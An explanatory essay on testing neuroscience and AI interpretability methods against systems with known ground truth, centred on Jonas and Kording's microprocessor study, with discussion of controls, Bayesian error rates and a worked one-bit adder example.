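# Validating analysis methods on simulated ground truth before applying them to real systems

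## Known systems and the microprocessor critique

Validation on known systems tests the methods that scientists use to explain how brains and artificial neural networks work. Researchers apply a method to a system they already understand, often a simulation they wrote themselves, and compare the method's output with the right answer. This is most useful in neuroscience and interpretability research, which have many methods but very few ways to check the results. Neuroscientists record from brains and try to infer what the cells compute, while interpretability researchers search inside trained AI models for the parts that produce a given behaviour.

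An analysis method always returns something. A clustering algorithm returns clusters, and a search for the important parts of a network returns a list of parts, whatever the network. For a brain, nobody has the design documents to check the results against. The same is true, less obviously, of a language model. Its builders can read every number inside it, but the training process that produced those numbers left no explanation of them. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares this to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

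Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability make the same mistakes. Analysts can decode a seen object's category from signals across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. In both cases, successful decoding does not show whether the system uses the decoded information.

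*Stars2Cells* (2026), which presents software for recognising the same neuron in recordings from different sessions, reviews partial ways to check these matches. Experimenters can tag some cells with a light-sensitive protein and confirm the identity of those cells, but they cannot use the tags to count false matches among the untagged majority. Researchers can score every match as right or wrong only in synthetic data, where the programmer assigned each neuron its identity.

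### Terms

An *analysis method* uses measurements of a system, or interventions on it (deliberate changes to its parts), to draw a conclusion about how the system works. For example, a researcher might silence a patch of a mouse's brain to find out whether the mouse needs it for navigation. *Ground truth* is the correct answer about how a system works, known independently of the method being tested, as a manufacturer knows the wiring of its own radio.

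A *known system* is a simulated, engineered or specially trained system whose ground truth is available, such as a simulated network whose connections the programmer chose. The *target system* is the one the researcher wants to learn about, such as a mouse's hippocampus or a commercial language model. *Recovery* means agreement between a method's results for a known system and that system's ground truth. *Modeling neural contrast sensitivity functions in human visual cortex* (2025) tested recovery for a brain imaging model. The researchers chose two sets of parameters for a model of visual responses, generated signals from them, added noise and fitted the model to the noisy signals. The median estimates were close to the chosen values, and the estimates varied more when there was more noise.

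Interpretability papers often compare a new method's results with a *circuit* that earlier researchers identified in an ordinary language model. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections said to produce one behaviour. These circuits don't meet the definition of ground truth because they weren't established independently. The earlier researchers found them by intervening on the model, which is also how the newer methods work. Agreement with such a circuit is useful evidence, but both results could share a mistake.

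Laboratory scientists have long called such tests controls. A *positive control* tests a method on a system that contains what the method should find, and a *negative control* tests it on a system that does not. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from growing a protective film. One well gets an antibiotic already known to block the film completely, and another gets no compound. If film grows in the first well or fails to grow in the second, something is wrong with the experiment and the results for the new compounds are suspect. Hunter and colleagues also reasonably object that "negative control" can mean no treatment in one paper and the current standard treatment in another.

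*Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis* (2025) advises biologists that negative controls, datasets with no expected effect, are usually easier to define than positive controls, datasets known to contain one. The same is true for neural networks. Scrambling a network's weights is easy, but planting a mechanism in it and making sure that the network uses it takes work.

### Sound mathematics, true findings and reliable methods

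Arguments about analysis methods often conflate three questions: whether the mathematics is sound, whether a particular finding is true, and whether the method tends to produce true findings.

Granger causality, a statistic popular in neuroscience, is mathematically sound but may not tell researchers what they want to know. It compares two models of a signal Y, one that predicts Y from its own past and another that also uses the past of a second signal, X. If the second model makes smaller errors, X "Granger-causes" Y, and the size of the improvement measures how strongly. In *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, Barrett and Barnett (2013) defended the statistic against critics who had noticed that it does not track the strength of the connections in the equations generating the data. They replied that it was never meant to do so, and that it works well for its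 intended purpose of measuring the reduction in prediction error. The critics had also produced a case where the statistic is zero for an influence they considered real. Barrett and Barnett answered that zero is the right value there because the past of Y already determines X completely, so X adds nothing to the prediction. That seems mathematically correct, but it doesn't help a researcher who takes the zero to mean that there is no connection.

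A finding can also be false when every statistical step is correct. Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* with a Lego robot that steered using living neurons in a dish. Each of the robot's two ultrasonic "eyes" stimulated the culture at a different site. An algorithm used the order in which eight of the neurons first fired to determine which side the nearest obstacle was on, then turned the wheels accordingly. The robot avoided obstacles for the whole 1,500-second run.

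The researchers then played the part of a physiologist who does not know the design and suspects that the culture represents the obstacle by its overall firing rate, regardless of which neuron fires when. They trained a classifier on 80% of the firing-rate data and tested it on the rest, where it identified the correct eye with an accuracy of 0.9. The firing rate did contain this information, but the robot's steering algorithm never used it. Many physiologists would still take the classifier's accuracy as good support for a firing-rate code. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of failure a mismatch between estimand and claim, meaning that the quantity measured is not the one the conclusion is about.

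The robot example does not show whether classifiers of this kind are generally misleading, because that depends on how often they give the right answer across many systems of a specified sort. A single finding cannot establish that rate, since even a correct one might be luck. Estimating it requires checking many findings against trustworthy answers, and hardly any such answers are available for brains and trained models.

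### Where the right answer comes from

Ground truth is available for engineered devices because somebody designed them. Their parts have names and documented functions, and an engineer can explain how the small parts make up the large ones. The Lego robot was only partly understood in this way, since nobody could have fully explained the neurons in the dish, but the researchers had written the rule connecting them to the wheels in their own code.

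Researchers know the rules of a simulation because they choose them. *Benchmarking spike source localization algorithms in high density probes* (2026) tests software that estimates a neuron's position from the voltages around it. The simulated recordings draw on 13 detailed models of rat brain cells. Each recording places 50 neurons near a probe with 384 contacts and adds electrical noise, and the researchers know where every neuron is and when it fired. They could also degrade the recordings in 25 steps and track how the software's performance changed. The simulated cells do not compute anything, so the recordings provide no ground truth about what neurons compute.

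Interpretability researchers can put an algorithm into a neural network, either by compiling a program directly into the weights or by training the network until it carries out the prescribed steps. InterpBench is a collection of small networks made this way. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of them to test *faithfulness*, a score for how well a circuit reproduces the whole network's outputs when the signals from the rest of the network are replaced. They swapped some of the known circuit's parts for others, keeping the size the same, and checked which version scored higher. On one network, with zeros as the replacement signals, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, it matched the network's answers on new inputs 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the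 better circuit did. Across the ten networks, this error rate ranged from 0% to 77% with zeros as the replacement, but stayed below 10% with signals taken from other prompts. Without a known circuit for comparison, a high score would have looked like success.

Methods can also be tested on data known to contain nothing to find. In 2009 researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis, which ran a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for their number, found small regions of the brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, an uncorrected analysis still found internal signals that correlated with whether the review was positive. The ground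 truth in such a test is limited to knowing that the effect is absent, but it is very easy to obtain.

### Donkey Kong on a simulated chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is the best-known call for testing methods on known systems. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a question-and-answer session on Reddit about the work, Jonas and Kording called the validation of neuroscience methods "a catch-22" because checking a method against the brain would require already knowing how the brain works. They therefore studied a microprocessor, a machine that people do understand, as though it were an animal.

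The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console. A separate team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, which are on-off switches. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment. Jonas and Kording used it to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, and treated each game as a behaviour. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games. The researchers then applied the standard tools of neuroscience and judged the results against the account of a processor that engineering students learn.

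Jonas and Kording began with lesions, the deliberate damage from which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and recorded a loss of function if the game failed to draw its first frame. For 1,560 transistors, the damage stopped all three games. For 200 it stopped two, for 186 exactly one, and for 1,565 none. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 transistors that each stopped one game are not specific to that game, although the usual logic of lesion studies would classify them as Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. They belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add binary digits, and a game fails if it needs the damaged part while starting up. The measurements were correct and cleaner than a biologist could hope for, so the error comes from the usual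 way of interpreting them. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation instead of running a whole game.

Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning, the tendency of a cell to be most active for a particular stimulus. For each transistor, they plotted how often it had recently switched on against the brightness of the last pixel sent to the screen. A small number showed strong tuning, and some of the curves resembled those in papers on the visual cortex. The study displays five such transistors, none of which is directly related to the brightness of the pixel. They suspect that the curves reflect different stages of the game, which differ both in what the chip is doing and in how bright the picture is.

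Granger causality did somewhat better. The researchers averaged the switching activity within each of five regions of the chip, roughly as an electrode picks up the summed activity of nearby cells, and tested which regions helped predict which others.

| Reported by the analysis | In the actual chip |
|---|---|
| The decoder, which translates instructions into control signals, influences the status bits | True |
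| The registers, which hold working data, influence the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic | True |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | False: they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (Pitfall) | False: it does |

The method found real links, but it also reported one that did not exist and missed a real one. A scientist without the chip's documentation could not have told which results were right. Kording complained on Reddit that the statisticians who compute such networks know the links are statistical regularities, while the experimentalists who use the results want to read them as causes.

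The study's introduction ends by recommending that researchers test a method on complicated engineered systems before relying on it to study something as complex as the brain. These systems should violate many of the same modelling assumptions as the brain does, which makes the test much stricter. Barrett and Barnett state that Granger causality, for example, is exact for signals that are weighted sums of their own and each other's past values plus random noise, with statistics that stay the same over time, and is an approximation for other signals. A programmer could easily simulate signals that meet these assumptions, and the method would pass. Brains and chips full of on-off switches both violate these assumptions, so a chip is a harder and more relevant test.

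Jonas and Kording called the procedure a sanity check, which is a weaker claim than its admirers sometimes make. They warned against tailoring methods too closely to processors and told readers to be sceptical about generalising from a chip to a brain. Whether even this weaker claim is justified is a separate question. The condition about violated assumptions is sometimes left out when others give similar advice. Phadikar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data‐Driven EEG‐fMRI Fusion*, reviewed 89 studies that combine electrical recordings of the brain with scanner images and found no universal standard for validating the results. They recommend testing on simulations with known sources before any use on real data, but do not ask that the simulations violate the methods' assumptions.

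## The argument for testing methods on known systems first

The case for testing methods on known systems rests on four premises:

1. Researchers cannot directly check a method's conclusions about the target system.
2. Methods produce plausible structure whether or not that structure explains anything.
3. A method that fails on a simpler, fully accessible system is unlikely to succeed on a harder one.
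4. Recovery on a known system makes the method's results on the target more credible.

Jonas and Kording supply material for all four, though they don't list them. Each has drawn objections and needs some qualification.

### Checking a conclusion on the target itself

Researchers may not need a stand-in system. If they think they know what part of a network does, they can predict what will happen when they change that part, then change it and look. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommended this approach for neural networks, with hypotheses of the form "changing the representation in this dimension should change the output in that one". As an example to follow, they cite a study of image-generating networks that identified sets of units controlling whether features such as windows or people appeared in the picture. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026),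 in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly require claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying AI models through their training, adds that such claims should predict when a model will fail and which interventions would change that.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes trying neuroscience's tools on trained networks, where researchers can read and alter every unit even though nobody knows what algorithm the network has learned. In her hypothetical example, a network classifies handwritten digits in noisy images. An analysis called demixed PCA splits the activity of one layer into components, some of which vary with the digit and others with the noise. If that split reflects how the network works, deleting the noise components should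 make it better at recognising digits. That improvement would confirm the method's result without requiring researchers to know the algorithm in advance.

A successful prediction of this kind is evidence, but often for a weaker claim than the researcher wants to make. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain song region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but permanently destroying the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so its effect overstates what the region itself contributes. In language models, the effect of removing an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, understates the head's contribution because later components partly make up for the loss, by different amounts for different inputs. In both cases the measured effect combines what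 the part does with how the rest of the system reacts to losing it.

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues more generally that knowing how to change a behaviour is different from understanding it. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can produce several behaviours. Krakauer gave The Atlantic the example of Parkinson's disease, in which patients move slowly and raising their dopamine speeds them up. The treatment is medically valuable, but its effect is consistent with both a loss of ability and a loss of motivation. In 2007 Krakauer asked patients to reach for objects at various speeds and found that they could move as fast as healthy people but were unconsciously reluctant to. Later experiments that raised and lowered dopamine in mice supported the motivational explanation.

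The Parkinson's case also counts against the argument, because a better experiment on the target separated the two explanations without any simulation. So the premise is too strong. Researchers can check many consequences of a conclusion on the target, but rival mechanisms often share those consequences. This difficulty is worse for brains than for AI models. Lindsay notes that the most informative experiment on a brain is often infeasible, whereas anyone with an AI model's weights can intervene on it as often as they like.

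Jonas and Kording also point out that testing a structure is fairly easy once somebody has proposed the right one. There are an enormous number of possible models of the brain, and existing data rule out few of them. Scientists use analysis methods to choose which models to test, so a method that keeps leading them to the wrong ones wastes time and effort, even if every experiment eventually exposes the mistake.

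### Plausible results from scrambled networks

Lindsay writes that high-dimensional systems are hard to understand but "easy to find stories in". The standard example is saliency maps, heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, such as a cat's ears. Leavitt and Morcos recount a 2018 experiment in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues reset networks' weights to random values, or trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Many of the saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no information about the network. The maps seemed sensible to people because people naturally look at edges.

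Leavitt and Morcos concluded that these methods had supplied "the answer we wanted to hear". They also cited two studies of whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do. The maps made no difference in one study and helped only weakly in the other.

Newer methods have the same weakness. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers then label each feature by what seems to activate it. According to *Position*, they too yield plausible interpretations of untrained networks. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes two other approaches to explaining language models, one based on attention and the other on inferring properties from internal representations. Both looked convincing under the standard evaluations, but their assumptions did not hold when the researchers added diagnostic controls.

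Some of this structure may be real. Even an untrained network passes on much of the structure of its inputs, so an autoencoder may correctly detect patterns in the text, and the mistake is attributing them to something the network learned. *Position* lists distinguishing computation from the structure of the data as an open problem. The failures of some methods also don't justify rejecting all of them. Adebayo and colleagues found the problem in many saliency methods but not in all of them, and Leavitt and Morcos credit later researchers with more robust ones.

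Both points are fair, but neither helps a researcher who has only the method's output. A heatmap can look equally good whether or not the method that produced it depends on the network. To find out, the researcher has to compare it with the method's output on a known system, and a network with scrambled weights is enough. This premise therefore supports negative controls at least as well as it supports simulating a microprocessor.

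### Does failure on a chip predict failure on a brain?

Neuroscientists were divided over the chip study from the start. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Jonas recalls presenting it at an MIT workshop. Some listeners said they'd thought of the same idea ten years earlier but never got around to it, while others accused him of attacking a straw man.

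Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told the magazine that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A brain can respond differently to the same situation, has spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewires itself whenever it learns. Evolution has specialised it for skills such as spotting an angry face, whereas a small team designed the chip to exact specifications. Any number of programs can run on the same chip, but in the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". He concluded that nobody should expect methods for understanding one to work on the other. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University accepted that inspecting a circuit's components rarely reveals its function, but he told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure on a chip does not show that a whole field, after decades of building specialised tools and theories, will fail on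 the brain.

Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has one type of transistor with three terminals, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can change any part of it. They also see important similarities, since the brain contains many modules that can switch their inputs and outputs, and its rhythms may serve as clock signals. They find "little reason" to think that the methods they tried would give more meaningful results on brains.

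This reply works well against Sejnowski's points about variability, spare circuits and rewiring. A brain that compensates for damage makes a lesion study harder to interpret, so compensation would not help a method that already fails without it. The reply is weaker on specialisation, because Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip. If one patch of cortex mostly handles faces, a researcher could learn more from damaging it than from damaging an adding circuit that every game uses. Jonas and Kording answer that the division of the brain into specialised areas may be an illusion, since researchers who look closely keep finding very mixed responses within a single area. That may be right, but it is a claim about brains, so experiments on a chip cannot settle it.

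Sejnowski's remark about software is partly right too. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, so studying the transistors alone would not reveal them, and a search for Donkey Kong transistors was bound to fail. But Jonas and Kording wanted the methods to explain how the processor fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, which is built into the hardware. They did not expect the methods to recover the rules of the game.

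The premise is defensible if limited to failures whose causes are also present in the target. Lesioning single transistors was misleading mainly because each game uses many operations at once. Animal behaviour has the same problem, since even a simple laboratory task draws on attention, several senses and movement, so the failure is a reason to doubt lesion studies of brains. A failure caused only by the chip's general-purpose design would be a much weaker reason to doubt them.

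Rafael Yuste of Columbia University, who develops tools for recording brain activity, told The Atlantic that this kind of criticism is misplaced. He thinks the brain remains a mystery because neuroscientists know so little about the activity of groups of neurons, the level between single neurons and behaviour. Studying these groups with the old tools was like watching television "by examining a single pixel at a time". If he is right, neuroscience needs better recording technology more than it needs better analysis methods.

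Jonas and Kording's work on the chip is a problem for Yuste. They recorded all the transistors at once and reduced their activity to six underlying patterns. Some of these tracked important signals, such as the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but the patterns did not explain how the chip processes information. This does not refute Yuste, because the technique could detect only linear relationships and ignored the chip's hierarchy, and the recordings covered only the start of each game. A defender of Yuste could say that nobody has yet tried a good circuit-level analysis, in which case the chip would be a sensible place to try it. Krakauer has a more basic objection. He thinks Yuste has merely replaced "neuron" with "neural circuit" and still assumes that understanding of the whole animal will follow automatically. Krakauer would have researchers work out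 the behaviour first and then look for its circuits.

### What a success is worth

Passing a test also doesn't necessarily show that a method works. Lindsay worries that researchers who know the correct answer in advance will steer their analysis towards it and then credit the method. Hand-made test data also tend to contain the simple mechanisms that people already expect, which favours methods that find simple mechanisms. She would be more impressed by a method that revealed a mechanism nobody had thought of. To limit selective reporting, she recommends that researchers choose their analyses and networks beforehand and publish every outcome. This would make it harder to steer towards the known answer, but it wouldn't address the problem of overly simple test data.

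*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) raises a related problem for interpretability. Researchers train networks called "model organisms" to have a particular trait, then test whether a method finds it. How they train the network strongly affects how interpretable it is, so a method could score well because its developers happened to train an easy network.

These are reasons to discount a success, though not to ignore it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a success can matter. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that claims of a certain type, such as "this component detects negation", are true 20% of the time. A method asserts the claim in 80% of the cases where it is true and in 30% of the cases where it is false. The second figure is its false-alarm rate. The probability that an asserted claim is true is then

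P(true | asserted) = (0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40.

So most of what the method asserts is wrong, even though it catches four out of five true claims. The result is easier to see with 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true and 800 false:

| False-alarm rate | True claims asserted | False claims asserted | Probability that an asserted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
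| 80% | 160 | 640 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 160 | 240 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 160 | 40 | 0.80 |

With a false-alarm rate of 80%, the method is as likely to produce a claim when it is false as when it is true, so the probability that a claim it produces is true stays at the original 20%. A saliency method that draws the same map for a trained network and a scrambled one is uninformative in the same way. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 30% to 5% doubles the probability from 0.40 to 0.80, while catching every true claim with the false-alarm rate still at 30% would raise it only to about 0.45. False alarms matter more here because there are four false claims for every true one.

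Testing a method on known systems lets researchers estimate its error rates, and then repair the method or drop it. A single success is weak evidence that a method is reliable. Suppose a method is equally likely to have a false-alarm rate of 5% or 30%, and it raises no false alarm when researchers test it on one false claim. The probability that its rate is 5% rises from 50% to only about 58%. If it raises no false alarms on ten independent false claims, the probability rises to about 95%.

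All of this assumes that a method's error rates are the same on the target system as on the known one. If a method has a false-alarm rate of 5% on simulated networks but 30% on brains, researchers will give its findings about brains a probability of 0.80 when they should give them 0.40. They could be worse off than if they had never run the test and had stayed suspicious of the method. Whether the rates carry over depends on how closely the known system resembles the target in the respects that cause errors.

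The assumption that 20% of the candidate claims are true also needs justifying. Whoever builds the known system decides how many claims are true of it, so the test cannot show how common true claims are in the brain. If only 5% were true there, more than half of the positive results would be false, even for the method with the 5% false-alarm rate.

### How strict the requirement should be

People who support testing on known systems disagree about what should happen to a method that fails. The strictest view is that a method must pass the test before it is used on a real system. Jonas and Kording often write this way. They ask for a sanity check first, and they call the microprocessor a "sieve for ideas", arguing that a good idea for understanding the brain should also help with the chip. They ask how anyone could expect a method to work on the brain if it cannot deal with a simple processor.

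Requiring every method to pass a test on a known system is too strict if some methods depend on features that the system lacks. For example, some neuroscientists study noise correlations, the tendency of neurons to vary together from one trial to the next. A chip that does the same thing every time has no such variation, and most artificial networks don't either. Lindsay notes that researchers could add noise to a network, but the results would then depend heavily on how they added it. Researchers would have to either ban these analyses or exempt them from the test, and neither choice would do much to show whether the analyses work on brains.

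Lindsay would require only that the test system meet the method's own assumptions, whereas Jonas and Kording want a system that breaks many of the assumptions the brain breaks. A strict rule makes the most sense under Lindsay's condition, because there is little reason to trust a method elsewhere if it gives the wrong answer even when all its assumptions hold, including the informal ones about why it should be useful. Failure on a system that breaks the assumptions is harder to interpret, because the brain may break them differently or less badly.

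Others treat test results as graded evidence. *Testing our tools* (2016), a Faculty of Language blog post about the chip study, takes a mild version of this view, arguing that if a method fails where the answer is known, researchers should be wary of over-interpreting its results elsewhere. Lindsay proposes a scale with four levels. At the lowest level, the analysis gives null or uninterpretable results. At the second, the results offer some intuition but are too vague to act on. At the third, they are clear enough to suggest a new experiment. A method reaches the highest level only if somebody runs that experiment and it confirms the insight. She wants researchers to try each method on many networks and tasks, since it might succeed on one and fail on another.

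Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade interpretation methods on five tiers, including whether results transfer to a wider scope and hold up in targeted prospective tests. They object to validating a method through isolated examples. They evaluate iterative random forests, a family of methods, on all five tiers and contrast them with methods for language models that have difficulty meeting particular tiers.

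Treating test results as graded evidence fits the Bayesian calculation better than setting a pass mark. A false-alarm rate of 10% is better than 30% and worse than 5%, but no particular rate separates acceptable methods from unacceptable ones. The disadvantage is that a researcher attached to a method can always call a bad result weak evidence against it and keep using it, which is harder to do with a fixed threshold, even an arbitrary one.

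The least demanding view is that known systems are useful because they show how a method fails. Jonas and Kording hold this view as well as the strict one, and recommend artificial systems as "a way of understanding failure modes". *LLMs Explain't* likewise defends publishing negative results because methods that seem intuitive can fail in subtle ways, which researchers need to identify to build better methods. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) applies the idea to research on tinnitus, the perception of sound with no outside source. It suggests that even trivial systems could help test tools, methods and theories, provided that researchers fully understand how those systems work.

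A known system needs to resemble the brain much less when it is used to improve methods, because a method's failure can suggest an improvement even if it doesn't predict how the method will perform on the brain. Jonas and Kording drew several suggestions from their results on the chip. A theory that processors contain adders would have given them something specific to search for. They also called for methods that look explicitly for hierarchy, or that combine data from several processors, as neuroscientists combine data from several animals.

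## Which criteria of understanding a known system can check

A researcher who tests a method on a known system must decide what counts as a right answer. Jonas and Kording mention several standards that scientists have proposed, such as the ability to repair a broken system or replace one of its parts. For the chip, they use a more demanding standard, the account an engineering student would give of it. An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another, which is easiest to see in a circuit small enough to check by hand.

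### A one-bit adder

The chip does arithmetic with circuits called adders. A one-bit adder handles a single column of a binary addition. Its inputs are one digit from each of the two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the digit *c* carried over from the previous column. Its outputs are the digit to write down (the sum) and the digit to carry to the next column:

sum = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

carry = (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ⊕ b))

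The symbols stand for logic gates. An ∧ gate ("and") outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an ∨ gate ("or") if at least one is, and a ⊕ gate ("exclusive or") if exactly one is. The circuit needs five gates, because the gate for a ⊕ b is used to compute both outputs.

| a, b, c | a ⊕ b | a ∧ b | c ∧ (a ⊕ b) | Sum | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
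| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Repairs and replacement parts

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed repair as the standard of understanding in a 2002 essay about whether a biologist could fix a radio. As Jonas and Kording summarise it, people understand a system once they can fix a broken one. In the essay, a critique of his own field, Lazebnik imagined biologists collecting many identical radios, shooting them with metal particles at short range and noting which damaged components went with which faults.

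Repair is easy to score on a known system because the researcher can plant the fault. Replacing the adder's five gates one at a time in random order fixes a single broken gate after three replacements on average, so a method has to average fewer than three.

The score also depends on the task. Suppose the a ∧ b gate is stuck at 0. The carry is then wrong on two of the eight possible inputs, (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and the sum is always right. A counter that goes up by one at a time can run on such adders without error, because b is 0 in every column and the added 1 comes in through c. A researcher who damages this gate and watches only the counter will see no deficit, and may conclude that the gate does nothing. The lesion experiments on the chip had the same limitation, since damage that did not stop a game from starting might still have caused problems later in play.

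Some faults produce the same outputs for every input. If the carry is always 1, for example, the a ∧ b gate, the c ∧ (a ⊕ b) gate, or the final ∨ gate could be stuck at 1. To find out which, the repairer has to measure signals inside the circuit.

A similar standard for understanding a single part is whether researchers can replace it. According to Jonas and Kording, researchers would understand a brain region if they could describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic component could take its place. Some neuroengineers are trying to build such replacements for sensory and memory systems. On a known system, researchers can test a replacement by swapping it in and counting the errors.

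A memory chip that stores the eight rows of the table could replace the adder without causing any errors. Its builder could have filled in the rows by trying every input, without knowing that the adder contained gates. Successful replacement therefore confirms an account of what a part does for the rest of the system, but not of how the part does it. Craver makes the same point about multiplication in *When mechanistic models explain*. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way.

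This is a weakness only if the researcher wants to know what happens inside the part. Someone trying to understand the whole processor may only need to know that a certain part performs addition.

### Marr's levels and the engineer's hierarchy

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, which for the adder is counting how many of its three inputs are 1 and giving the count in binary. The algorithmic level concerns the steps the system takes. This adder first combines a and b, then brings in c. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, which here are transistors wired as gates.

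Two systems can match at one level and differ at the next. Another way to get the carry is to check each pair of inputs and output 1 if both members of any pair are 1:

carry = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)

It gives the same answer in all eight cases but never uses a ⊕ b. Krakauer and colleagues describe an example from nature. Barn owls locate sounds in the dark from the difference in when they reach each ear. Signals from the ears travel along delay lines to cells that detect when two signals arrive together, which turns a difference in time into a position in the brain. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and different circuitry.

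With a known system, researchers can score an answer separately at each of Marr's levels. They check outputs at the computational level, intermediate values such as a ⊕ b at the algorithmic level, and wiring at the implementation level. A single mark for "understanding" would hide large differences between levels. Biologists know every cell and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, so they would get nearly full marks for wiring, yet Krakauer and colleagues describe the understanding of how this structure produces the worm's behaviour as "frustratingly incomplete".

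The account that Jonas and Kording wanted for the chip spans several levels. Transistors make up gates, gates make up adders, and adders belong to an arithmetic unit. The top level is the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. Engineers know where each module lies on the silicon and how its outputs depend on its inputs. A researcher could therefore score separately the tasks of finding a module's boundaries, working out its function and placing it correctly in the hierarchy.

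Jonas and Kording did not keep such a score, and one of their examples shows why it would have helped. An algorithm from their earlier work sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into types by their wiring. One type stored digital state, and two others mostly acted as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse. Physically, though, the chip has only one type of transistor. Someone grading the results against the parts list would mark the types wrong, while someone using an engineer's description of the circuit would give partial credit. Jonas and Kording concluded that the results came nowhere near explaining how the processor works. That is fair for the whole hierarchy, but it overlooks the roles the algorithm did find.

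The hierarchy also helps researchers discount true but unimportant findings. For example, Jonas and Kording found rhythms specific to each region in the regional averages they used for Granger causality, much like the rhythms neuroscientists record from brains. The rhythms were real, but their frequencies and locations were by-products of the computation. An engineer's account of the system would not include them, so a method would get no credit for detecting them.

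### Equivalence plus compression

An engineer's account is also much shorter than a list of transistors. A lookup table is a manageable description of a one-bit adder, but a table for an adder that takes two eight-digit binary numbers and a carry would need 131,072 rows. The phrase "adds two numbers and a carry" describes the same adder in six words.

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, turned this difference into a score. They gave language models circuits in the form of lists of gates and had them write readable hardware designs. An answer first had to be formally equivalent to the original, meaning that a computer proof showed that the two always produce the same outputs, whatever the sequence of inputs. A gate-by-gate copy would pass this check, so Efe and colleagues also measured compression:

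R = 1 − (Boolean operators in the answer / Boolean operators in the original)

The score R is 0 for a copy and 1 for an answer without Boolean operators (symbols such as ∧, ∨ and ⊕). An attempt succeeded if the answer was equivalent and R was above 60%. At least one attempt succeeded for 17 of the 21 pairs of a language model and a design.

The rule does not require anyone to judge whether an answer is insightful, which is a considerable advantage over comparing results with a textbook by eye. But a high score does not always indicate a good explanation. For the one-bit adder, the expression a + b + c contains no Boolean operators, so it gets a perfect score of 1. The eight-row lookup table contains none either and also scores 1, although it only lists what the circuit does. Efe and colleagues warn that tables and arithmetic can inflate R.

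The better of these answers still leaves out the mechanism. Someone who knows only that the circuit computes a + b + c cannot tell whether it uses a ⊕ b or checks the inputs in pairs. This difference hardly matters to an engineer who wants a design to read and modify, but it matters a lot to a neuroscientist who wants to know how a circuit adds. The proof of equivalence also requires a complete description of the original, which nobody has for a brain.

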